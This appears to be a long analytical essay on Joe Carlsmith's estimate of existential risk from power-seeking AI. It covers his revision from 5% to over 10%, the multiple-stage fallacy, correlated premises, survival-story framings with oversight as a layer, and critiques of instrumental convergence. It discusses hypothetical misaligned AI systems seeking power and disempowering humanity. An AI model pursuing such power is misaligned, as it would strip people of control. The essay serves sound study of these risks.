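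In another of his examples, written before GPT-6 existed, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. She will probably become more worried, but only from 42% to 50%.

Now suppose that GPT-6 feels remote to her, so she guesses that her estimate would be only 20% if it turned out to be scary smart. That gives her 18% today. Then GPT-6 comes out, it is as smart as she expected, and her estimate rises to 50%. Carlsmith points out that someone could take her money. Before the release, she would agree that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, because she thinks the ticket would be worth $20 in that case. After the release, she thinks the ticket is worth $50 but has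 to sell it for $30, even though she has learned only that the condition in the agreement was met. Carlsmith believes he made this kind of mistake with his 5%.

The rule also limits how much anyone can expect a credence to grow. A person should think there is at most a 50% chance that her credence will ever double. If she were at 5% and gave herself a 60% chance of reaching 10%, her average future credence would be at least 6%, which is higher than her current one. By the same reasoning, the chance that a credence will ever grow tenfold is at most 10%. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can likewise give at most a 1% chance to ever being as low as 99%, because her credence in survival would have to grow a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%.

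In 2021, then, Carlsmith should have thought he had at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%. He should have put the chance lower than that, because 50% is right only if his estimate would fall to zero whenever it didn't double. For example, if he had expected to end up at either 10% or 4%, the chance of 10% would have been one in six. That is unlikely but not astonishing, so the doubling alone doesn't prove that he was inconsistent.

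He also warns against taking this kind of calculation too seriously. A person asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10<sup>50</sup> and change it a moment later to one in 10<sup>40</sup>. By the rule, she should have been almost certain that she would never move so far. But she moved without any strong new evidence, because she had no settled opinion and made up both numbers. Carlsmith thinks estimates of AI risk are more meaningful than this, but he doesn't want people to stay near a bad number just to look consistent.

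Carlsmith reported that his estimate swung between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and those swings can't all have been responses to evidence. A person with consistent beliefs whose estimate is 5% can give at most a 50% chance to its reaching 10%, and once there, at most about a 95% chance to its returning to 5%. The chance of five such round trips is therefore at most about 2%. If she expects to make one every few weeks, something other than evidence is moving her estimate. Katja Grace, a researcher who discussed the essay with Carlsmith, suggested that people can keep only some of the considerations in mind at once, and different ones on different days. These swings make the revision harder to interpret, because the new total was only just outside their range.

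### When worry should rise first

Grace gave Carlsmith an example in which someone can predict that she will probably become more worried about something that probably won't happen. If his 5% had been right, he might have expected to become less worried over time, since evidence usually points towards the truth and he thought there would probably be no catastrophe. In Grace's example, a woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down the river. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8%. A mile along, there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that she will find no sign, and then her chance of dying goes up to 10%.

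Timelines works somewhat like the waterfall. Someone who gave it 65%, and thought the danger was small if APS systems did arrive, should have expected to become more worried as those systems got closer. But on Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, complete certainty about Timelines would raise the total only from 5.1% to 7.9%. In March 2022 nobody was certain about Timelines, and it wasn't one of the premises he said he had raised the most. So the waterfall can explain why a reader who accepted his original numbers should be more worried in 2026, but not why his own estimate was over 10% in 2022.

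By the same arithmetic, if the revised estimate was 10% with Timelines at 65%, it should be about 15% now that Timelines is close to 100%, other things being equal.

Grace's example also assumes that the woman can't hear how big the waterfall is until she reaches it. Carlsmith thinks some of the danger from AI may similarly stay hidden until shortly before things go wrong, but he expects clues and thinks people should work hard to find them. Researchers test current models to look for such clues, and good or bad results should change the estimate well before the size of the danger becomes obvious.

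### Two readings of the revision

Carlsmith raised his report's headline estimate from 5% to over 10%, said publicly that the old figure was too low, and made little effort to defend it. He also advises readers not to feel bound by their own earlier estimates. One could take this as proof that he protects no part of his estimate from revision.

The revision is good evidence that Carlsmith wasn't protecting the 5% figure. But a critic would be more likely to suspect him of protecting the claim that the risk is serious, and raising the estimate doesn't test that claim. Similarly, a Newtonian who became more confident after the discovery of Neptune had not shown that he would become less confident after astronomers failed to find Vulcan. We would need to see how Carlsmith responds to reasons for lowering the estimate to learn whether he protects the claim.

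Carlsmith says in the essay that if he meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should conclude that he had been missing something. He also recalls hearing someone who was worried about AI say, in 2018, that they would accept experiments as a reason for concern but only abstract arguments as a reason for comfort. Carlsmith comments that evidence doesn't work this way. His stated policy passes the Direction test. He has also said that the superforecasters' lower numbers made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he published no lower total afterwards, so it is hard to know how much the policy has affected his estimates.

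A less friendly reading is that Carlsmith held the conclusion fixed and made the premises fit. The order of events gives this some support, since he first decided that the total was too low and then needed higher credences in the premises, which he has never specified. In the original argument, the total was meant to follow from the premises. A reader who accepted all six credences in 2021 can't learn from the revision which of them was wrong, and so has no specific change to agree or disagree with.

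This reading can't be right as it stands, because Carlsmith's conclusion rose from 5% to over 10%. He held fixed a judgement about how worried he would be if APS systems existed, and when the product of his premises conflicted with this judgement, he gave up the product.

That can be sensible. A builder might price a renovation by adding up the materials and hours for each room, get £40,000, and then remember that her last ten jobs of this size each cost about £60,000. She should raise her estimate, even though she can't yet say whether she has been too optimistic about the plumbing or the roof. Her two estimates conflict, and consistency requires only that she change at least one of them. This is much like Duhem's problem, except that the conflict is between two opinions rather than between a theory and an observation.

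The builder knows which opinion to give up because she has ten earlier jobs to go by. Carlsmith had no earlier encounters with APS systems, only a prediction of his own feelings. He could also have made his views consistent by keeping the 8% and deciding that the fear he imagined would be exaggerated. He mentions a case where this would be right. A man with a phobia of flying knows that he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane, but he shouldn't raise his estimate now to match.

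Carlsmith calls the choice a judgement call. He trusts his future self because that person will have seen more, and because people often accept a danger in the abstract without taking it in. For example, a young man going off to war may agree that some of his friends will probably die, and still be unprepared when they do. Carlsmith thought he had been making this mistake himself, by accepting the arguments about AI for years without feeling very worried. When he raised the number, he was overruling the calm he felt at the time rather than simply giving in to fear.

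The case is reasonable but not strong. War stories are about a danger that turned out to be real, so they can't help decide whether this one is. Carlsmith also admits that people sometimes react surprisingly little when AI does something they had expected to find frightening, such as beating them at chess. And he had warned in the report that he talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, most of whom were already concerned about it, and that he expected this to distort his thinking in ways that would be hard to correct. A single judgement about how frightening APS systems will be seems at least as exposed to that influence as six separate credences with reasons attached.

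By late 2026 the best models arguably qualify as APS systems, so Carlsmith can compare the prediction with how he actually feels. In November 2025 he described people as moving far too fast with far too little understanding, which fits the prediction well enough. But this is a weak test, because he expected to be worried and still is.

### What would tell the readings apart

The most useful record would be a dated list of the six credences before and after the revision, with a reason for each change. If Carlsmith had raised Disempowerment because he had noticed, for example, how badly governments handled the pandemic, he would have been responding to evidence about a premise in the ordinary way. Raising four premises by the same proportion on the same day would instead mean that he had worked backwards from the total.

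Such a list may exist. When Carlsmith was asked at Harvard how he got his numbers, he said he had given himself a small survey over several weeks and looked at the medians and how much his answers varied. He also asked himself whether he would rather win $10,000 if a claim were true or if he drew a red ball from an urn in which 70% of the balls were red. Someone who prefers the urn has a credence below 70% in the claim. If he had repeated the survey in 2022 and published both sets of answers, readers could have seen which premises he had given new probabilities.

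It would also help to have a direct estimate of the total, written down before the credences are multiplied. The superforecasters' survey came close to this. Carlsmith reports that it asked whether the product of their credences differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. A series of such pairs from Carlsmith would show which number he changed when the two disagreed. If he sometimes lowered his direct estimate because the product was low, the premises would be influencing his view of the total risk. They would be closer to an explanation of a view he held for other reasons if he always changed the credences in the premises instead.

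Without the revised credences, nobody can work out how he should respond to new evidence either, because the same evidence can lower the same total by different amounts. Suppose one person reaches 10% by raising Alignment difficulty to 78%, and another by raising Disempowerment to 78% and leaving Alignment difficulty at 40%. Several years of good behaviour by AI systems in real use then persuade both to halve their odds on Alignment difficulty, and nothing else changes. The first person's credence in Alignment difficulty falls from 78% to 64%, which lowers the total to 8.2%. The second person's falls from 40% to 25%, which lowers the total to 6.3%.

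## Whether splitting the argument into steps fixes the answer

Both of these people still use Carlsmith's six premises. Evidence can change the probability of a premise, but the list of premises has no probability to change, because it isn't a claim. So the list may not be open to revision even if every credence is. Some of Carlsmith's critics think his 5% came mostly from the list, because almost anyone who assigns reasonable-looking probabilities to six premises will get a low final estimate, whatever the facts about AI are.

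### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked, returned to the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* in early 2016. Trump had passed the first four stages by then, so Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

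Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy. He objected to the method because he thought it could make almost any event look unlikely, which he attributed to three mistakes.

The most important error is failing to update on the earlier steps. Stage five only matters if Trump has won the first four, and if he has, he is probably a much stronger candidate than Silver thought. Forecasters may know they should allow for this and still adjust too little, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

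People are also reluctant to use extreme probabilities. The markets' 74% meant that Trump had roughly a 90% chance at one of the remaining stages and 80% at the other, and a pundit who gave those numbers would have sounded overconfident. Someone who won't go that high can lower the probability of anything by adding stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so.

The last mistake is ignoring other routes to the conclusion. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much to Silver's forecast, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's text, gives an example from that forecast. The sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which didn't happen because Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth.

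One example is not much evidence against a method, especially since Yudkowsky chose that example when he could already see that the forecast looked bad. His other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. The post split success into many steps and arrived at a low probability. Yudkowsky called this ridiculous.

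Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied to each charge. He had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and said so in a footnote. He knew of no other route to revival that seemed at all likely. He was not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up. He granted that it is very hard to imagine having watched several unlikely things happen, and that people should therefore take this kind of estimate less seriously. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone had a 75% chance of ruining the plan. He compared this to giving 50% to a war, and also 50% each to a war with Russia and a war with China, which would put the chance of some war above 50% unless those two wars could only happen together.

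Kaufman still thought that splitting up an estimate usually helps. Businesses predict how many people will buy something online by estimating what share of visitors will get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. On Kaufman's Facebook page, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

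This is decent evidence that multiplying steps is not a mistake in itself. It is weaker support for Carlsmith, because a shop can base its estimates on thousands of earlier customers and soon finds out if those estimates are wrong. He had to guess his probabilities for a sequence of events that nobody has ever seen.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith knew about the fallacy when he wrote the report, and he lists all three worries just before giving his credences. He answers that short arguments have the opposite fault, because a person who estimates the chance of catastrophe in one go may not notice how many separate things it requires. Some outcomes do require many things, and then a low probability is correct. In a later exchange, he gave the example of predicting that next New Year's Day you will be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery.

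Carlsmith gave a more serious example in 2021, in reply to a commenter who doubted that six-step arguments with probabilities had ever produced much insight. He said that *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, can easily be read as a many-step argument too: superintelligence will arrive eventually, its abilities may grow very quickly, the first such system would then probably gain a decisive advantage, and aligning it will be tricky. Bostrom didn't put numbers on these steps, so readers can't tell how likely he thought the whole sequence was.

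The three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix (65%, 35% and 20%) leaves out Incentives and merges the last three premises into one. He also wrote "positive" versions, which ask for the probability that things will be fine, to catch the bias of people who think it more virtuous to be sceptical and so give a low probability to whatever claim is in front of them. In the short positive version, there is a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. If they are feasible, there is a 65% chance that aligning them won't be much harder, and if aligning them is much harder, there is an 80% chance that they still won't cause a catastrophe. Together these give about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of disaster.

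All the versions give about 5%, as Carlsmith intended. He admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he doubted that the exercise removed much bias. The test would have been better if he had filled in the short version first, or had asked someone who had never seen the long one to fill it in.

The short argument requires less than the long one, since catastrophe can follow without strong incentives, so its probability should be at least as high. Carlsmith's numbers make it slightly lower, at 4.6% compared with 5.1% for the long argument. He would be right to call this difference noise, but using fewer steps did not produce the higher estimate that the fallacy would lead one to expect.

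### Did the number of premises produce the 5%?

Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), thought that splitting the argument into steps had largely determined Carlsmith's answer. He calculated what would happen if someone simply tried to look reasonably uncertain about each step. Giving each step about 50% would produce 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities came mostly from this habit.

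His own estimates came to 77% with three premises and about 69% with six, and he took the gap as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the same tendency in himself.

The match with 4.4% doesn't prove much. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's credences is 61% for the six premises and 36% for the three in the short version. Someone drawn towards 50% would have got a much higher total from the short version. But Carlsmith fitted the short version to the long one, so its low numbers can't show that he wasn't drawn towards 50% when he first wrote down the six.

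Splitting one premise further shows what the habit would do. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment, then divides the premise into two steps: AI systems gain power faster than people can take it back, and the loss becomes permanent. To be consistent, she needs two credences that multiply to 40%, such as about 63% each. If she instead gives each step a modest-looking 50%, Disempowerment falls to 25% and the total falls from 5.1% to 3.2%, although she has learned nothing about AI. She could find the mistake by comparing the 25% with her original 40%.

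This is a real danger, but it comes from how people assign probabilities to the premises. Using the same six premises, Carlsmith got about 40% when he tried the highest values he found plausible, and Soares got 69%. So the premises alone can't fix the answer, though they may well influence someone who hasn't made up her mind.

### Catastrophes that the premises leave out

The product covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, so Carlsmith calls it a lower bound. The cases it leaves out include systems built out of scientific curiosity, dangerous systems that people deploy by accident even though nobody found them attractive to deploy, and systems that seek power without meeting his definition of APS. He allows one or two percentage points for such cases, which would make them about 16% to 28% of the total risk.

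When Bensinger objected to the 5% in 2021, he guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy was the main source of their disagreement about method. Carlsmith replied by going through the premises to see which could be false in a world where a catastrophe still happened. He argued that the Timelines premise doesn't require much, and that almost any AI takeover would include a trillion dollars of damage, the disempowerment of humanity and a catastrophe. The cases his estimate missed would therefore mostly be ones where Incentives or Alignment difficulty is false. He didn't think these made up more than about half of the risk, and he asked Bensinger to name any that did. If they made up exactly half, the total risk would be about 10%.

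That seems a good answer to the charge of ignoring other routes, but it is irrelevant to whether the six credences are too low. Carlsmith doubted that people who disagreed with his total would accept his premises and object only to multiplying them.

The phrase "lower bound" is also easy to misread, because the bound depends on the six credences being right. Someone who thinks 40% is far too high for Alignment difficulty has no reason to accept that the risk is at least 5%.

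Critics sometimes misstate the premise they dispute. In a 2025 online discussion, Yudkowsky cited the report as a case of the fallacy and described it as giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another participant called this false. The 80% is for *strong incentives* to build *APS systems*, a narrower category than AI agents, and people might try to build something without strong incentives. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

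The person who corrected him agreed that the report suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy, but put the Incentives premise at only 90% to 95%, because some other kind of AI might do the same work better by the time anyone can build APS systems. A third participant found it hard to imagine a definition of "strong incentives" that the world hadn't already met, and offered to bet on it. The wording of the premise clearly affects people's estimates. But raising Incentives from 80% to 100% adds only 1.3 percentage points to the original total of 5%, so disagreement about this premise can't explain the difference between that total and Yudkowsky's much gloomier view.

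### When one cause affects several premises

Failing to update on earlier steps could cause a much larger error. The numbers in this example are made up, but chosen to match Carlsmith's.

Suppose people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do it. There are two equally likely possibilities. In the "hard" world, AI systems are difficult to understand and institutions are bad at dealing with them. In the "easy" world, both problems are much milder. Within each world, the next three premises have these probabilities, each assuming that the ones above it are true:

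| Premise | Hard world | Easy world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 44.1% | 0.4% | 22.3% |

The average for each of the three premises matches Carlsmith's credence, and multiplying these averages gives 10.4%. But the chance that all three are true is the average of 44.1% and 0.4%, or about 22%. Multiplying that by 65% for Timelines, 80% for Incentives and 95% for Catastrophe gives a total of 11%, whereas starting from 10.4% gives 5%.

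The error comes from using the plain averages for the later premises. Someone who learns that alignment is difficult should raise her credence that she is in the hard world from 50% to 87.5%. The probability of High-impact failures is then 84%, not 65%. If those failures happen too, she should be 94% sure that she is in the hard world, which makes the probability of Disempowerment 66%. The product is now 40% × 84% × 66%, or 22%, which is the right answer. Multiplying six premises therefore gives the right answer as long as each credence is conditional on all the premises before it.

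A comment under Yudkowsky's post makes the same point about Kaufman's estimate. Kaufman gave about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a big and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. The commenter doubted that anyone could adjust dozens of probabilities for every explanation of that kind.

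A common cause doesn't always raise the total. Suppose people in the hard world notice how hard alignment is and become very careful, while people in the easy world get careless. If we swap the probabilities of High-impact failures to reflect this, using 40% in the hard world and 90% in the easy one, the averages stay the same, but the chance of all three falls to 10.3% and the total to 5.1%. Carlsmith expected warning shots to make people more careful, so we can't dismiss this possibility.

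It is hard to tell from the report whether he made the error. He does say that High-impact failures becomes a lot more likely once the earlier premises are true, and that a world with a trillion dollars of such damage is in dire shape, so he was at least trying to condition properly on them. But in his replies to Soares, published in November 2021, he said he had been thinking about raising his estimate for Disempowerment because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might be more closely connected than he had assumed. He gave this specific reason for changing one premise a few months before he announced that his total was above 10%. Raising Disempowerment alone from 40% to 66%, as in the example above, would bring his original total to 8.5%.

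Yudkowsky's description also fits Carlsmith's later explanation of the revision, that picturing himself facing APS systems worried him more than his numbers implied.

Carlsmith told Soares that the best remedy is to find whatever connects the premises and make it a premise too. If Trump's chances mostly depended on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should have asked about that directly, while leaving some chance that he would win even if he wasn't. For AI, Carlsmith suggested very fast progress, general incompetence in civilisation's response, or "Eliezer is right about stuff". He noted that the difficulty of alignment, the date when APS systems arrive and the quality of the world's response don't seem closely related as facts. They may be connected mainly in the forecaster's beliefs, because someone who discovers that Yudkowsky was right about one will trust him more about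 the others.

He said he hoped to work on arguments of this kind. They would be harder for readers to use, because a reader can form an opinion about whether alignment is difficult, but it is much less clear what would count as evidence that Yudkowsky is right about things in general.

### Does survival or catastrophe need more to go right?

Soares also objected that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as needing six conditions, so people survive if any one of them fails. The three-premise version doesn't answer this objection, and Carlsmith's positive versions keep the same structure. Someone who gives 50% to each way of surviving in the six-premise version gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival, so reversing the wording doesn't remove the bias.

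Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He offered an example, without endorsing the numbers, in which people survive to 2070 only if they have at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%), and researchers are competent and take the problem seriously (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so a forecaster who seems as cautious as Carlsmith can arrive at a 77.5% chance of disaster.

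Carlsmith found this helpful but said the conclusion depends on whether people really need all three conditions. They might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If the chance of surviving when at least one condition fails is 30%, for instance, the overall chance of survival rises to 46%. So Soares's argument can be criticized for neglecting routes to survival, just as Carlsmith's is criticized for neglecting routes to catastrophe.

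Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, made a related criticism. He wanted Carlsmith to ask how people could reach a state in which nobody will deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity, much as a good player of a strategy board game thinks about how to reach a position from which she will probably win, and doesn't only try to avoid losing on each turn. He thought that the report's premises lead readers to picture one system or group of systems and ask whether it would take over. That makes it hard to account for how many developers there may be. For example, if each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

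Carlsmith agreed that such a safe state is important and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thought estimating the chance of a really good future would bring in too many other issues, including people misusing well-behaved AI, disasters unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely mediocre. Lifland accepted that some of this was outside the report's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

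Listing many routes to disaster can also mislead. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, TFD observes that someone who overestimates the probability of each route will overestimate the total. If she gives each of ten independent routes a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 65%. If the right figure for each is 3%, the total is only 26%. TFD adds that people seldom do this calculation explicitly, and are more likely to just say that there are many ways for things to go wrong.

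It makes no logical difference whether the probabilities are multiplied for catastrophe or for survival, because "catastrophe requires all six" and "survival requires one of the six to fail" mean the same thing. The disagreement is about what happens by default. Carlsmith said that his whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that predictions of this type are generally wrong. Bensinger thought the world was heading for this catastrophe unless there was some exciting surprise. Each will find a different list of premises natural, but neither list includes a premise about the default that they could debate.

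### Dividing the question by ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a much shorter argument, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then look for ways in which one of these two claims could be false. They find four:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
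- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the ways humanity might survive to slices of Swiss cheese, each a layer of safety with holes in it. Humanity survives if even one layer holds. They say this division shifts the burden of proof, because a sceptic can't simply call every story about disaster speculative. She has to say how people will survive, and her story may be speculative too. If she relies on a worldwide ban, for example, countries would have to cooperate even though each would like the benefits of more advanced AI.

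This approach is much closer to Carlsmith's than it looks. To get the probability of disaster, it multiplies the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. A person who gives each of the four failures 50% gets 6.25%. Soares's worry about middling numbers therefore applies here too, and in the same direction, despite the emphasis on survival. For the result to fall below 1%, each layer needs about a 68% chance of holding if the earlier ones have failed. That doesn't look unreasonable on its face, so the case for substantial risk has to come from the difficulties with each story rather than from the way the question is divided.

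The layers can also fail from a shared cause. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their work, Grossi (2025) argues that the relations between the layers make disaster more likely than it might first seem. For instance, competition between countries could both prevent a ban and leave developers with too little time for oversight.

Dung, a philosopher who has written his own premise-by-premise argument, points out that a list of premises like Carlsmith's tends to make the risk estimate too low because it leaves out some ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, while a list of survival stories tends to make it too high because it leaves out some ways to survive. One missing survival story he noticed is a world where many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned, stop one another from taking control. Nobody oversees these systems in the usual sense, and people survive because no single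 system is strong enough to destroy them.

Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add this as a fifth story. They also conceded that their method gives an upper bound, though they expect the overestimate to be small. They compare the method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels. He could stay away for some other reason, but that would be a bit strange. The analogy is not very reassuring, because we lack the experience with civilisations surviving superhuman AI that we have with people missing parties.

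Dung recommends using both methods and comparing the results. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one set of credences must be wrong. This would be a valuable check on Carlsmith's numbers, and he couldn't pass it just by rewording his premises. But both lists would need to be about the same event. Carlsmith asks about the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and wouldn't count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free to run their own lives.

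### Is the list a hard core?

On the Blame test, the list of premises would look protected if Carlsmith always responded to trouble by changing the credences and never by questioning how he had divided the argument. When his total seemed too low, he did say that the probabilities had shifted, and he kept the same six premises for the superforecasters' survey. But he also told the Harvard students that having so many premises might have pushed the total down, so he was willing to blame the list. Keeping it for the survey also had a practical advantage, because it let him compare the superforecasters' credences with his own.

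More clearly, Carlsmith could give up the six-premise list without ending the argument. His appendix reaches the same conclusion from three premises, and he says that dividing the argument into many more might be valuable. In his replies to Soares, he even tries a version with two steps, that human-level AI arrives by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about how likely it is to end in disaster. But he thinks the argument can be shortened only so far, because it depends on three claims that reasonable people can doubt separately: AI happens, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Giving up any of these claims would end the argument.

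Carlsmith assigns no credence to the list of premises itself, so the list gets a "yes" on the Credence test, but only as a definition would. The claim that the six premises cover most of the risk could be protected. Carlsmith put rough numbers on that claim when he added a percentage point or two for other cases and said they probably didn't make up more than half of the risk.

On Direction, Carlsmith asked both Bensinger and Soares for scenarios that his premises miss, and told Soares he would like to see any other formulations he had. He accepted that the product is a lower bound and said that Soares's way of framing survival was useful. These responses suggest he was willing to count points against his own division of the argument. He could have done more about them, since he has apparently never published the version based on common causes that he hoped to write. Most people therefore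 still meet his argument as six premises, but his failure to publish the other version is weak evidence that he is protecting them.

Only the Credence test gives a "yes", and a trivial one, so Carlsmith's list of premises doesn't qualify as a hard core. It is more like one of Agassi's frameworks for directing attention. A reader who works through the premises will spend more time on what has to happen for AI to take over than on what would end the danger.

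## Assumptions in the report that carry no number

Before Carlsmith reaches his first premise, he makes several claims that he never gives a credence. A reader can replace all six of his numbers without having to say whether she accepts these claims, so they are the likeliest place to find a hard core. There are four of them:

- Intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force in the world.
- Building agents much more intelligent than people is playing with fire.
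- Agents that plan well and understand the world will, by default, have a reason to gain power, because it helps with almost any objective.
- Talking about a system's "objectives" is a useful way to explain and predict what it does.

The claims about intelligent agency and playing with fire make up the backdrop picture. The claim about power is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on wanting power as an instrument.

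One footnote makes these claims look a lot like a hard core. Some writers had suggested that the arguments for AI risk had drifted over the years, but Carlsmith answers that for him, and for various others he knows, the "basic thrust" has been "pretty constant". He sums it up as the idea that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were bad, might have default incentives to disempower people. Much as Lakatos described, this central idea stayed the same while Carlsmith gave up much of the belt around it. He puts less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden jump in AI abilities, on systems that improve themselves, and on one actor coming to dominate the world. He also tries not to rely on treating AI systems as maximisers of a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome.

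But a claim held for good reasons can look the same as a protected one, so whether Carlsmith protects these four assumptions depends on how he responds to objections to them.

### The backdrop picture

Carlsmith cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, a vast open pit in Utah, as evidence of what intelligent agency can do. No other species does anything similar, and he thinks something about human minds is central to the explanation. He also doubts that people are anywhere near the limit. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick about two billion times, and the skull limits the size of the brain.

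Writers often use an analogy to support the claim about playing with fire. The analogy is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees, mostly because humans are more intelligent, so chimpanzees would have been wise to hesitate before creating humans. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", and he raises objections to it. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. An uneducated person alone in the wild would often do worse than a chimpanzee, so human power may depend a great deal on culture and technology. He gives most weight to a third objection, that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will have a lot of control over how they build AI.

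Someone determined to protect the analogy would be unlikely to write that paragraph. But the concessions barely weaken Carlsmith's conclusion, because he concludes only that "some worry" about playing with fire persists, and only a very strong objection would remove all worry.

### Where the four claims enter the numbers

The assumption that intelligent agency is powerful matters most for the High-impact failures and Disempowerment premises. Suppose AI systems become better than anyone at research and persuasion, but the world barely changes because experiments still take years and people still ignore good arguments. A misaligned system would then have fewer ways to do a trillion dollars of damage, and the credences in both premises should fall.

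Objectives are part of the definitions of an APS system and of misaligned behaviour. Part of Carlsmith's 20% doubt about Incentives comes from the possibility that neural networks that don't plan in the relevant sense will do most of the useful work. So the 20% includes some doubt about objectives, but Carlsmith doesn't say how much.

Instrumental convergence mainly affects Alignment difficulty. Carlsmith applies it to APS systems that are not fully aligned and that sometimes use their planning and their understanding of power to pursue bad objectives. He says we should expect such a system, by default, to seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs. If this is wrong, developers could build many flawed systems that never seek power. He imagines the flawed electrical grid system planning cleverly but never considering a plan that involves gaining power. He writes that it would be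 great news for safety if developers could easily train systems like this.

Evidence against instrumental convergence would lower Carlsmith's estimate, even though the report gives that hypothesis no number of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives instrumental convergence 80%. She thinks Alignment difficulty has a 50% chance of being true if instrumental convergence holds, and almost none if it doesn't. That gives her Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment difficulty. If evidence then halves her credence in instrumental convergence, Alignment difficulty falls to 20%, and the original total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%.

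It affects the credence in High-impact failures less than one might expect, because that credence is already conditional on Alignment difficulty. Under that premise, people find it hard to avoid building tempting systems that seek power. The remaining questions are how much power the systems seek and how much damage they do.

The claim about playing with fire doesn't enter any premise. It is closer to a short version of the conclusion.

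### Three claims about power

The most careful recent attack on instrumental convergence is by Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that people who appeal to it tend to run together three claims about things such as power:

- Goal Realization: they would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them.
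- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if successful, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence goes from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit with the single word "implying". Thorstad thinks this is too quick, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is larger still. Nearly everyone wants a salary, few people rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad adds that this isn't only because they expect to fail, since most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

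His distinction resolves an apparent conflict in Carlsmith's report, which says that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition" and soon afterwards that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim. Both statements can be right, because Goal Realization is close to true by definition, but only evidence can show whether the systems people actually train will pursue power. If someone kept defending Goal Pursuit by pointing out that power is useful, no evidence could count against the argument.

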